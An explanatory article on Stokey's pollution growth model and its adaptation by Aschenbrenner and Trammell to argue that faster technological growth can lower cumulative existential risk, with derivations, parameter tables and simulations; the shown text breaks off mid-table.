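# Stokey's Pollution Model and the Argument That Faster Growth Lowers Existential Risk

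## How does Stokey's model make pollution rise and then fall with income?

In 1998, the economist Nancy Stokey published a growth model of industrial pollution that bears on whether getting richer makes a society more dangerous or safer. Starting in 2019, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later joined by Philip Trammell, applied her reasoning to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They replaced pollution with a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that such a catastrophe occurs, and argued that faster growth can raise the chance of long-run survival. Many of that argument's strengths and weaknesses already appear in the pollution model.

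Stokey wanted to explain the environmental Kuznets curve, a pattern in which pollution first rises and then falls as income grows. The curve is named after Simon Kuznets, who in 1955 described a similar rise and fall in income inequality. In the early 1990s, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found the curve in data on some pollutants, though not all. Horii and Ikefuji (2014) note in *Environment and Growth* that researchers have not found this pattern for carbon dioxide, and Stern (2004) read the newer evidence as suggesting that emissions may keep rising with income.

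In Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), the curve results from the choices of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets policy to maximise society's discounted utility. Utility measures how well off people are, and discounting gives later utility less weight. No such planner exists, and some economists explain the curve by politics instead. But imagining one shows what a society would do if it weighed benefits against drawbacks consistently and could enforce its decisions. The account below follows the restatement of her model in Brock and Taylor's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (2004), a review of the theory and evidence.

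The planner's choices depend on diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra hundred dollars matters much more to someone who has almost nothing than to a millionaire. The curvature of utility, σ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption rises by one per cent, the value of an extra unit falls by about σ per cent. Doubling someone's consumption therefore halves the value of an extra dollar if σ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if σ is 2.

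### The static model

Let A be potential output, the most that society could consume if it gave up nothing for cleanliness. The planner picks the share kept, z, a fraction between 0 and 1. Consumption c and pollution P are then

c = Az

P = Az^β, with β greater than 1.

Stokey describes z as an index of production techniques, running from clean to dirty. Brock and Taylor show that choosing z amounts to devoting the remaining share of output, 1 − z, to abatement, meaning any effort that reduces pollution. Because β exceeds 1, giving up a little output cuts pollution more than proportionally. With β = 2, giving up the first one per cent of output removes about two per cent of the pollution. As z shrinks, each further unit of output given up removes less pollution than the last.

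Society's utility is the benefit of consumption minus the harm from pollution:

U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − (B/θ)P^θ

Here B is the weight on pollution and θ (Stokey writes γ) is the convexity of damage, which sets how steeply harm rises with the amount of pollution. When σ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the first term.

To find the best z, suppose the planner raises it by one per cent. Consumption goes up by one per cent, and since an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−σ), the gain is one hundredth of c^(1−σ). Pollution goes up by β per cent, and the added harm is one hundredth of βBP^θ. The planner keeps raising z as long as the gain exceeds the harm.

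In a poor society it is larger all the way up to z = 1. With nothing spent on abatement, consumption and pollution both equal A, so the planner compares A^(1−σ) with βBA^θ. Provided θ + σ is greater than 1, the gain wins whenever A lies below the threshold

A* = (1/(βB))^(1/(θ+σ−1)).

Below A*, the planner chooses not to abate any pollution, so pollution rises in step with output. Even the first unit of abatement, which removes the most pollution for the consumption given up, removes too little to be worth that lost consumption.

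Above the threshold the planner sets z so that gain and harm balance:

c^(1−σ) = βBP^θ

The left side of this equation is the value of a one per cent rise in consumption. In a richer society, one per cent amounts to more units of consumption, but each extra unit is worth less. If σ is greater than 1, the fall in value per unit outweighs the increase in units, so the left side shrinks as consumption grows, and pollution has to shrink with it. If σ is less than 1, the left side grows, and the planner accepts more pollution even while spending a rising share of output on abatement.

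Substituting for c and P gives the rates. Above the threshold z varies as A to the power −(θ+σ−1)/(βθ+σ−1), and pollution varies as A to the power

−(β−1)(σ−1)/(βθ+σ−1).

When β and θ + σ are both above 1, pollution falls as potential output grows if σ exceeds 1, stays flat if σ equals 1, and keeps rising if σ is below 1. Consumption grows in all three cases.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not Stokey's. With σ = β = θ = 2 and B = 1/2, the threshold is A = 1. Above the threshold, z equals A^(−3/5) and pollution equals A^(−1/5). The last column of the table changes only σ, to 0.5, and the threshold stays the same.

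| Potential output A | Share kept z (σ = 2) | Consumption c (σ = 2) | Pollution P (σ = 2) | Pollution P (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 1,024 | 1/64 | 16 | 0.25 | 2.69 |

With σ = 2, pollution doubles as A rises from 1/2 to 1, then returns to its starting level only when A reaches 32. The curve is therefore lopsided, with a sharp corner at the top, where abatement begins at A = 1. At A = 32, the planner gives up seven eighths of potential output but still consumes four times as much as at A = 1.

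If σ is above 1, the total utility from consumption approaches a limit, however rich people become. Lieb (2002), in *The environmental Kuznets curve and satiation*, reaches a related result in a model where consumption itself causes the pollution. In that model, it is optimal not to abate pollution at low incomes, and satiation in consumption is enough to make pollution fall as incomes rise further. Brock and Taylor cite the growth theorists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who thought the assumption of a σ above 1 particularly strong, and add that many economists doubt that demand for a clean environment rises as steeply with income as such models require.

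### Are there limits to growth?

The static model cannot show whether growth has limits, the question in Stokey's title, because potential output, A, rises for reasons outside the model. Stokey therefore let society accumulate capital, the machines and buildings that people produce and then use in further production. In one version, potential output is a fixed multiple of capital, A = κK, where K is the capital stock and κ is a constant level of technology. Economists call this an AK model (their A is the κ here). Without pollution, such an economy can grow forever, because each new machine adds as much to output as the one before.

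Pollution lowers the return on that machine. An extra unit of capital adds κz to output, but at the planner's chosen z, the harm from its pollution is worth a fraction 1/β of that added output, so the net return is κz(1 − 1/β). Both κ and β are constant, but regulation pushes z down as the economy grows, so the return falls. Accumulation eventually stops, when the return only just covers wear and tear and the planner's impatience. As Horii and Ikefuji summarise the result, sustained growth is not optimal while technology stays constant. The planner could still build more machines but decides they are no longer worth it, so growth stops without a collapse.

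Brock and Taylor attribute the result to a mismatch between Stokey's assumptions about capital and abatement. In a common interpretation of AK models, knowledge spreads between firms and cancels the diminishing returns to capital. Stokey's model has no similar effect for abatement, so abatement keeps getting more expensive.

The answer changes if technology improves by itself (exogenous technical progress). Better technology then raises the productivity of capital, which can offset the effect of stricter regulation and keep the return on capital steady. Growth continues, though more slowly than it would without pollution, and pollution falls if σ is greater than 1, the same condition as before. Stokey also assumed a constant population. Brock and Taylor show that if population grows fast enough relative to technical progress, an economy that relies on abatement alone cannot have both rising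 income per head and falling pollution.

Stokey found that taxes and vouchers (tradable rights to pollute) do better than direct regulation because they give investors the right incentives to accumulate capital. Under direct regulation, an investor who follows the rule about techniques collects the whole κz and ignores the pollution that the extra capital adds.

### The cost of abatement

As A grows without limit, z tends to zero, so the share of potential output spent on abatement tends to one. In the last row of the table it is already above 98 per cent. Brock and Taylor regard this as the model's main failing, because abatement has been cheap. By most methods, its cost in the United States is no more than 1 to 2 per cent of GDP, and figures for other rich countries are similar. Between 1971 and 2001 American emissions of the six main regulated air pollutants fell by a quarter on average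 while GDP rose by 161 per cent, and the cost share hardly moved. These figures may well miss part of the cost. Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen, whom Brock and Taylor cite, used a model of the American economy to estimate that environmental rules had lowered output by 2.6 per cent, which is still far from a share that tends to one.

The model's implied effect of regulation on growth also looks too large. With the parameters Stokey chose to reproduce the Kuznets curve, income per head would grow at 4 per cent a year without regulation and at about 1.6 per cent with it. Brock and Taylor call this reduction far too high and attribute it to her value of β, which is 3. At that value, an optimal pollution tax would collect a third of output. They think a share of about 2 per cent is more realistic, which corresponds to a β of 50, and they estimate that regulation would then slow growth only slightly.

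The static formula gives a rough check of how much of the objection survives a higher β. Suppose σ = θ = 2 and A grows 2.6-fold from the threshold, about as much as American GDP grew in those thirty years. If β = 3, pollution falls by about a quarter, which is close to the record, but abatement takes a third of potential output. If β = 50, pollution falls by more than a third and abatement takes only about 3 per cent. Over a few decades, then, the problem is mostly the value of β. A higher β only delays the problem over a very long run, because in the model abatement's share of potential output tends to one for any finite β.

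A higher β does not improve the model's timing. Below the threshold the planner spends nothing on abatement, so pollution per unit of output should stay constant until total pollution peaks. Brock and Taylor (2010), in *The Green Solow model*, show that American emissions per dollar of GDP were already falling in 1948, at a roughly constant rate, some 25 years before total emissions of sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide peaked. They note, however, that several American cities were making serious efforts to reduce smoke well before the federal rules of the 1970s, so abatement did not start from zero. Still, a steady decline over half a century does not look much like the model's switch from no abatement to some.

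### Cleaner technology as an alternative

Brock and Taylor's own explanation is technical progress in abatement. Their Green Solow model adds pollution to Robert Solow's standard 1956 growth model, in which society saves a fixed share of its output. Society also spends a fixed share on abatement, and emissions per unit of output fall at a constant rate because cleaning methods keep improving. In the long run, total emissions fall if that rate exceeds the growth rate of total output, which is the growth rate of output per head plus that of population.

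Pollution rises at first because a country with little capital grows faster than its technology gets cleaner. Growth slows as capital accumulates, and emissions start to fall once the steady improvement in abatement technology outpaces it. In one simulation, output per head eventually grows by 1 per cent a year, population by 2 per cent and abatement technology by 5 per cent, so emissions fall by 2 per cent a year. Pollution follows a Kuznets curve whether society spends 0.5 per cent of output on abatement or 10 per cent.

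This model has no planner, no threshold and no σ, and policy never gets stricter. A country's pollution can therefore follow the curve even if its people never become more willing to pay for clean air, so the observed curve by itself is poor evidence that σ exceeds 1. Stern complained more generally that models that generate the curve are fairly easy to build and that nobody had tested them.

In another model, Brock and Taylor reintroduce the planner and let abatement improve with practice, which keeps the social cost of removing a unit of pollution constant. People no longer have to make ever larger sacrifices, so the planner chooses growth with falling pollution even if σ is not above 1.

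Leaded petrol is better evidence for Stokey's idea that richer societies choose stricter rules. Brock and Taylor discuss a study by Hank Hilton and Arik Levinson of lead emissions in 48 countries between 1972 and 1992. After 1983, richer countries had less lead in each gallon of petrol, which is hard to explain except by policy. Total lead emissions in that period rose and then fell with income. Before 1983, when lead's harm to health was less well known, emissions only rose with income.

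## What changes when pollution is replaced by a risk of extinction?

In Stokey's model, pollution lowers utility for as long as it lasts. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and it destroys all later utility. A planner who faces this risk has to weigh consumption now against a small probability of losing the whole future. Aschenbrenner and Trammell have used different models of this choice in different versions of their paper, all of which have the same title.

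### The versions

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a preliminary draft dated 2 September, Aschenbrenner (2019) built a model in which society decides how many of its workers and scientists should work on safety. Aschenbrenner used Stokey's paper only as an analogy, pointing out that in both models richer people care less about extra consumption and more about other things. The draft took much of its set-up from Charles Jones's work on growth and the value of life. Aschenbrenner (2020), which the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at Oxford, published under the same title as Working Paper 6-2020, kept a model in which society directs its own research.

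Trammell then joined Aschenbrenner as an author, and they replaced the model. In their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, GPI Working Paper 13-2024), technology advances by itself along a single path, and the planner decides only how much consumption to give up for safety. They call their hazard rate formula "closely analogous" to Stokey's damage function. The derivation below follows the 7 December 2024 version.

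A year later, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examined instead which growth rate of technology minimises risk, and concluded that it is typically positive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits a 2026 version of that paper with separating risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. These are often called state risk, which comes from having a technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing it. The two models described here contain only state risk.

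### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The area under the hazard rate over all future time is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is

S = e^(−X).

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year, cumulative risk (the hazard rate summed over time) reaches 0.1 after a century and 1 after a thousand years. Humanity then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the thousand years. Over unlimited time, cumulative risk is infinite, so the probability of survival is zero. The same is true for any constant hazard rate above zero.

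Survival here means only that humanity never destroys itself, because both models leave out natural causes of extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year.

### The 2019 model

In Aschenbrenner's first model everyone is either a worker or a scientist, and both groups divide between a consumption sector and a safety sector. Workers produce goods, and scientists produce ideas that make the workers in their sector more productive. Safety goods include anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe, from laboratory protection to treaties on nuclear weapons. The hazard rate is

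δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−η),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. A one per cent rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε per cent, and a one per cent rise in safety output lowers it by η per cent (the draft writes β for η). The formula uses totals because the risk of a nuclear winter depends on how many weapons exist, not on how many there are per person.

If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−η). A bigger economy is therefore safer if ε is below η, and more dangerous if ε is above it. Aschenbrenner regards the difference ε − η as a measure of how fragile the world is.

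Suppose society always keeps the same fraction of its workers and scientists in the safety sector. If ε is below η, the hazard rate falls exponentially towards zero, and humanity has a chance of surviving without ever becoming more careful. If ε equals η, the hazard rate settles at a constant and catastrophe is certain. If ε is above η, the hazard rate grows without limit.

A planner can improve on this by moving people into safety work as society gets richer. When ε is moderately above η, the outcome depends on σ, the curvature of utility. If σ is greater than 1, people move into safety work fast enough that the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially. If σ is 1 or less, they still move, but too slowly, and the hazard rate levels off above zero.

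No planner can help when ε is far above η. In this model growth comes from ideas and ideas come from people, so in the long run safety output per head can grow at most at R times the growth rate of population, n. R summarises the returns to research. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per head merely stays constant. Total consumption then grows at rate n, total safety output at (1 + R)n, and the hazard rate at

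εn − η(1 + R)n = (ε − η − ηR)n.

If (ε − η)/η is greater than R, catastrophe is certain whatever society does. The hazard rate keeps rising even though almost everyone is producing safety. Halting population growth would not help for long, because safety ideas would stop growing too and the hazard rate would stay at whatever level it had reached. Letting consumption fall forever could contain the risk, but it would eventually make life worse than death.

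Aschenbrenner did not think this case was far-fetched. Jones and Paul Romer give a plausible range for R of 1/2 to 2, and if R is 1/2, an ε of 3/4 and an η just below 1/2 are enough to produce this case. He still set it aside because he thought ε was more likely to be only moderately above η. He added that no policy could make a difference if ε were far above η. He inferred that ε exceeds η because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing, but he had no good data on that spending.

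He ran a simulation with ε = 0.4, η = 0.3 and σ = 1.5, and a hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent a year today. In it, the hazard rate rises for centuries before it falls, and the probability of survival from today onwards is 19.3 per cent.

### The 2024 model

The joint paper of 2024 has no scientists, no separate safety technology and no population growth to drive research. Potential output, A, which also measures the level of technology, grows at a constant rate g. As in Stokey's model, the planner chooses the share kept, z:

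c = Az

δ = δ̄ A^α z^β.

Here α is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous unless the planner gives up some consumption. Since β is greater than 1, safety efforts have diminishing returns.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also require β to be greater than α. Replacing z with c/A turns the hazard rate into δ̄A^(α−β)c^β. If β exceeds α, the planner can lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption constant and putting all additional output into safety. If it does not, only a collapse in consumption could prevent a catastrophe, and they count such a collapse as another way of destroying civilisation. The 2024 model thus excludes by assumption the kind of world in which the 2019 model makes catastrophe certain. In Stokey's model, α is 1, so requiring β to exceed 1 satisfies both requirements.

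Utility from consumption c is (c^(1−σ) − 1)/(1−σ), or the logarithm of c when σ is 1. Death has zero utility, as does life at a consumption level of 1. The planner discounts future utility at rate ρ. The value of the future, v, is the expected discounted utility that a catastrophe would destroy.

As in Stokey's model, raising z by one per cent brings extra consumption worth one hundredth of c^(1−σ). The hazard rate rises by β per cent, so the probability of catastrophe per unit of time goes up by one hundredth of βδ, and a catastrophe would cost v. The planner balances the two when

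c^(1−σ) = βδv.

At low levels of technology the gain is larger even at z = 1. The planner then sacrifices nothing for safety, and the hazard rate, δ̄A^α, rises at rate αg. Meanwhile v grows, because better technology makes a better future possible. Once A passes a threshold, the planner starts to cut z.

The growth rates follow from the balance condition. Write g_c, g_z, g_δ and g_v for the growth rates of consumption, share kept, hazard rate and value of the future. The two sides of the condition have to change at the same rate, so

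(1−σ)g_c = g_δ + g_v.

If σ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed 1/(σ−1), so v can never exceed 1/(ρ(σ−1)), and g_v dies away to zero. The definitions of c and δ give g_c = g + g_z and g_δ = αg + βg_z. Solving for g_z shows that z eventually falls at rate (α+σ−1)g/(β+σ−1). Consumption then grows at rate

(β−α)g/(β+σ−1),

and the hazard rate falls at rate

(β−α)(σ−1)g/(β+σ−1).

The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, a hazard rate that first rises and then falls as technology advances. The long-run rates do not depend on the discount rate. An impatient planner values the future less and so tolerates more risk at each level of technology, but the hazard rate eventually falls as fast as it would under a patient planner.

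### The correspondence with Stokey

Above her threshold, Stokey's planner sets c^(1−σ) = βBP^θ, with P = Az^β. If α and θ are both 1 and B is replaced with δ̄v, then BP becomes δ̄vAz^β, which equals δv, and Stokey's condition is identical to the one for extinction risk. The long-run rates also match. With θ = 1, pollution in Stokey's model is proportional to A^(−k), where k = (β−1)(σ−1)/(β+σ−1), and the hazard rate falls at rate kg.

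Setting θ to 1 is natural for a probability, since doubling the hazard rate doubles the expected loss. Replacing B with δ̄v changes the model more, because B is a constant measure of how much people dislike pollution, whereas v depends on future growth, the planner's patience and the chance of survival. While v is still rising, the planner has an extra reason to cut risk, so the hazard rate falls faster than it does in the long run.

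### When a falling hazard is not enough

For pollution it matters whether the curve bends down. Survival requires more, because the whole area under the hazard curve has to be finite.

| Curvature of utility | Pollution above Stokey's threshold | Hazard rate in the long run (2024 model) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | Keeps rising | Settles at a positive constant | Zero |
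| σ equal to 1 | Stays flat | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| σ above 1 | Falls | Falls exponentially | Positive |

In the first two rows, the hazard rate follows a better path than pollution because v grows without limit when σ is 1 or less, so the planner has more and more to lose and takes more care. With σ below 1, v eventually grows at the same rate as c^(1−σ), so a constant hazard rate keeps the two sides of the condition in balance. If σ is 0.5, α is 1, β is 2, and g and ρ are both 2 per cent, this hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a year.

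In the middle row, where σ = 1 and the other values are the same, the probability of surviving forever is zero even though the hazard rate keeps falling toward zero. The hazard rate approaches 1/t, where t is time in years, so it is about 0.1 per cent in year 1,000 and 0.01 per cent in year 10,000. But the area under 1/t between any year and twice that year is always about 0.69, which corresponds to a survival probability of one half. Humanity therefore has an even chance of getting from year 1,000 to year 2,000, another even chance of getting from there to year 4,000, and so on without end, and the product of these probabilities approaches zero.

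An exponential decline leaves a finite area under the hazard curve, so in this model survival is possible only if σ exceeds 1. The chance of survival rises from zero without a jump as σ passes 1. It is tiny when σ is only slightly above 1, because the hazard rate then falls so slowly that the area is very large.

### The baseline simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with σ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and growth and discount rates of 2 per cent. Their simulation starts in 1949, which they suggest as the year when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. Today's hazard rate in the simulation is about 0.1 per cent a year. It rises by 2 per cent a year for roughly another 25 years, to a peak of just under 0.18 per cent (calculated from the formula), and then declines. The probability of survival from today onwards is about 65 per cent.

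In the long run, the planner keeps a share of potential output that falls by 1.2 per cent a year. Consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 173 years. By the formula for z, the planner is giving up about 70 per cent of potential output a century after the peak.

Most of the danger also comes after the peak. A survival probability of 65 per cent means a cumulative risk of about 0.43, of which the 25 years of rising hazard contribute only about 0.03. The survival probability therefore depends heavily on how fast the hazard rate falls after the peak, and so on β and σ.

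Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ partly to put the peak around year 100 and make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast. They also matched today's hazard rate to a much-cited figure from the 2007 climate review by Nicholas Stern (not the Stern who criticised the environmental Kuznets curve). The starting level of technology has a firmer basis, because it makes an extra year of life today worth four times annual consumption per head, close to an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019.

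In their appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a very different β from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 per cent. Spending about 0.06 per cent of world consumption would therefore reduce the risk by more than 5 per cent, which implies a β of at least 87. With β at 87 and the other parameters unchanged, the hazard rate would eventually fall by about 1 per cent a year and consumption would grow almost as fast as technology. But the planner would already have been cutting risk in 1949, so the peak would lie in the past. An estimate for the first small sacrifices is also weak evidence about the large ones that the model requires later, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not treat it as evidence that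 β is constant.

The sharp corner at the peak, which Stokey's curve shares, matters less. It means the hazard rate rises only while society sacrifices nothing for safety, a feature Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede is unappealing. They show that if the first safety measures are extremely effective, the peak becomes smooth and the long-run rates of decline stay the same. In another variant, society protects each unit of consumption with several independent safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent a catastrophe. The hazard rate then eventually falls at (σ−1)g, or 1 per cent a year with σ = 1.5, and survival is again possible.

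The argument still requires σ to exceed 1 after these changes, and there is real evidence that it does. Aschenbrenner cited Deborah Lucas's work on asset prices, Raj Chetty's on labour supply and Robert Hall's on saving, all of which suggest a σ above 1. Hall found that people shift consumption between periods only weakly in response to interest rates, which implies a σ well above 1 in this kind of utility function. The joint paper draws on much the same literature for its value of 1.5.

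These studies measure how people trade off money, work and time at the incomes they have. They do not settle Brock and Taylor's doubts about Stokey, which concerned how strongly the demand for a clean environment rises with income. Data on wages or share prices also cannot show what happens to σ at incomes many times higher than today's, and the probability of survival in the model depends on σ remaining above 1 as consumption grows without limit.

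## When does faster growth lower the total risk?

The existential risk Kuznets curve describes how the hazard rate changes as technology advances, regardless of how fast it advances, so the curve does not by itself imply that faster growth is safer. That claim rests on a separate calculation, which does not require a planner or a utility function.

### Counting risk by technology level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level includes both dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. Let Ȧ be the speed of development, the amount by which A rises per year. Crossing a small step dA then takes dA/Ȧ years, so cumulative risk can be added up over technology levels instead of dates:

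X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA.

If a stretch of development has a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year and takes 50 years, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If society crosses it in 25 years instead, it adds 0.05. As long as technology keeps advancing without limit, society passes through every level of technology exactly once, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each level.

An acceleration, meaning faster passage through a given range of levels that leaves a lasting lead, lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite. If it is infinite, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite, and the probability of survival is zero either way. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite cumulative risk finite. Faster growth does not reduce the chance of surviving forever in any of these cases, even if it raises the hazard rate at first. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and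 Aschenbrenner ask whether risky growth is an "illusion".

Even when the total risk is infinite, speed can affect how long humanity lasts. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 per cent a year, so catastrophe comes after 200 years on average. A society that stopped developing at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would last 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in the 2024 version of their paper that acceleration can lower civilisation's life expectancy in this way when σ is below 1.

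### Why stagnation ends in catastrophe

If technology stops advancing, the hazard rate stays at its current level forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Permanent stagnation therefore removes any chance of survival that further progress would have offered. Returning to an earlier state would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sets the world back to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate was perhaps much lower. Humanity would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

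Growth that fades too quickly has the same result. Suppose that σ is above 1 and that technology eventually grows as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially. In the 2024 model, survival is possible only if

k > (β+σ−1)/((β−α)(σ−1)).

With the baseline values of σ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, k has to exceed 5. The growth rate of technology is k/t, so it would have to exceed 5 per cent in year 100 and 0.5 per cent in year 1,000. If technology grew as the fourth power of time, it would advance without limit, but catastrophe would still be certain.

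### Two separate steps

The argument that faster growth lowers existential risk has two steps. The first uses Stokey's wealth effect, in which people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. If σ exceeds 1, the hazard rate then falls fast enough to make cumulative risk finite. The second step adds up risk over levels of technology instead of dates. Faster growth lowers this finite total because the world spends less time at each level. The second step requires only that the hazard rate depend on the level of technology and not on the date or the speed of growth.

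The second step does not require σ to exceed 1. Cumulative risk might be finite because later technologies are themselves protective, however much people are willing to pay for safety. Stokey's reasoning also does not guarantee that speed helps, because fast development may itself be dangerous even on a path where a planner eventually makes the world safe.

### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the second step with their baseline simulation, in which the probability of survival from today on is about 65 per cent. They suppose that technology jumps today to the level it would otherwise have reached in ten years, a rise of about 22 per cent, and then grows at 2 per cent a year as before. The planner makes the same choice at each level of technology, so history continues from the point it would have reached in ten years.

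The world skips the risk of those ten years. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 2 per cent a year, so the skipped area is

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011.

The probability of survival is therefore multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011. This raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, all of which come from the skipped years.

The leap would put the people alive at the time in more danger. Until the hazard rate peaks, 15 years after the leap, it is 22 per cent higher than it would have been without the leap. By the simulation's formula, this raises the chance of catastrophe over those 15 years from about 1.7 to 2.1 per cent. The leap still lowers the total risk because, after the peak, the hazard rate falls to each level ten years earlier than it otherwise would. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer slower growth, and the 2025 slides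 make the same point.

### Expected growth and present safety

A gradual acceleration can lower the hazard rate at a given level of technology, as well as shorten exposure. If the planner knows that growth will be faster from now on, the value of the future, v, rises before anyone has become richer. A catastrophe would then destroy more value, so the planner gives up more consumption to prevent one. Once safety efforts have begun, the hazard rate at a given level of technology is proportional to v^(−β/(β+σ−1)). With the baseline values, a one per cent rise in v lowers the hazard rate by about 0.8 per cent.

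This extra gain is limited because v has an upper limit when σ exceeds 1. In the baseline simulation that limit is 100, and by the model's formulas v is already about 73 when the hazard rate peaks. However fast growth is expected to be, it could therefore lower the hazard rate at that point by only about a fifth. Before the planner has any reason to spend on safety, a small rise in v changes only the date when spending begins.

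Greater patience also raises v. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent rise in the level of technology and an equally large proportional cut in the discount rate have effects of comparable scale. With their baseline values, however, 10 per cent more technology lowers the long-run hazard rate by about 2 per cent, whereas dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 per cent. More technology has the larger effect only if σ exceeds 2 + α/(β−α), which is 3 with these values.

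### Acceleration in the 2019 model

In the 2019 draft, where a growing population drives economic growth, Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth during the dangerous period raises risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. He also thought that even a short stagnation could substantially reduce that chance. He kept the conclusion about faster growth in the 2020 version.

In the 2024 model, a temporary increase in technology raises the hazard rate if it comes before the hazard rate's peak and lowers it if it comes afterwards. Only a lasting increase is certain to lower the total risk.

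In an online discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader asked why many of its graphs span hundreds of years, when people debating risk from AI mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead. The time span affects how far we can rely on the conclusion, because the extra danger comes early, while the benefit depends on the model still being right centuries from now.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from Aschenbrenner's 2020 model and related work by Charles Jones. It presents the case for acceleration as counter-intuitive but possible in some scenarios and concludes that safety deserves more consideration than faster growth, other things being equal.

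### When only the danger speeds up

All these results assume that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. Let the hazard rate be

δ = A/(1+t)².

Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous, while some protective factor, such as a set of policies and tools, improves over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology grows. Let technology grow as (1+t)^k, so that the hazard rate is (1+t)^(k−2). The area under this curve is 1/(1−k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

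With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the probability of survival is about 13.5 per cent. With k = 0.9, cumulative risk is 10 and the probability of survival is about one in 22,000. If k is above 1, survival is impossible, although the hazard rate still falls towards zero as long as k is below 2.

The change from dates to levels fails here because the hazard rate at a given technology level now depends on when society reaches it. If society gets there earlier, it has less protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore limit their claim to faster movement along a path society would have followed anyway. Subsidising a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have developed, or developing it before the matching safeguards, can raise cumulative risk.

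Under optimal policy, the planner responds as soon as technology changes, so safety does not follow a schedule independent of technology. How far real policy falls short of this is a separate question.

### Risk from the act of developing technology

So far all the risk has been state risk. An experiment that goes wrong in a virology laboratory is an example of transition risk. To include such dangers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development as well:

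δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ z^β.

The new parameter, ζ, is the percentage rise in the hazard rate when development speeds up by one per cent. If z stays fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level, so it multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

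The middle case corresponds to Jones's 2016 model, in which developing technology resembles Russian roulette. Each discovery carries a chance of catastrophe that does not depend on how many others happen at the same time. Making discoveries faster brings the danger forward but does not change the number of discoveries. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also interpret that model as having ζ = 1. In both of Jones's models, stopping becomes optimal at some level of technology, and the speed at which society reaches that level has no direct effect on cumulative risk.

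Slowing down therefore affects transition risk very differently from stopping, because a society that slows down still carries out every experiment eventually, while one that stops avoids all the later ones. If there is no state risk, a society that stops is perfectly safe from then on.

Optimal policy makes acceleration look better. Once safety efforts have begun, faster development leads the planner to cut the share kept, z, in proportion to Ȧ^(−ζ/(β+σ−1)). Substituting this into the hazard rate and dividing by the speed shows that a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

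ζ < 1 + β/(σ−1).

With β = 2 and σ = 1.5, the boundary moves from 1 to 5. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of development at a given level of technology. The figures come from the formulas, with α adjusted so that α + ζ stays at 1, as in the baseline.

| ζ | Risk at that level, policy unchanged | Consumption under optimal policy | Risk at that level under optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
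| 0 | × 0.50 | × 1.00 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.87 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.76 | × 0.57 |
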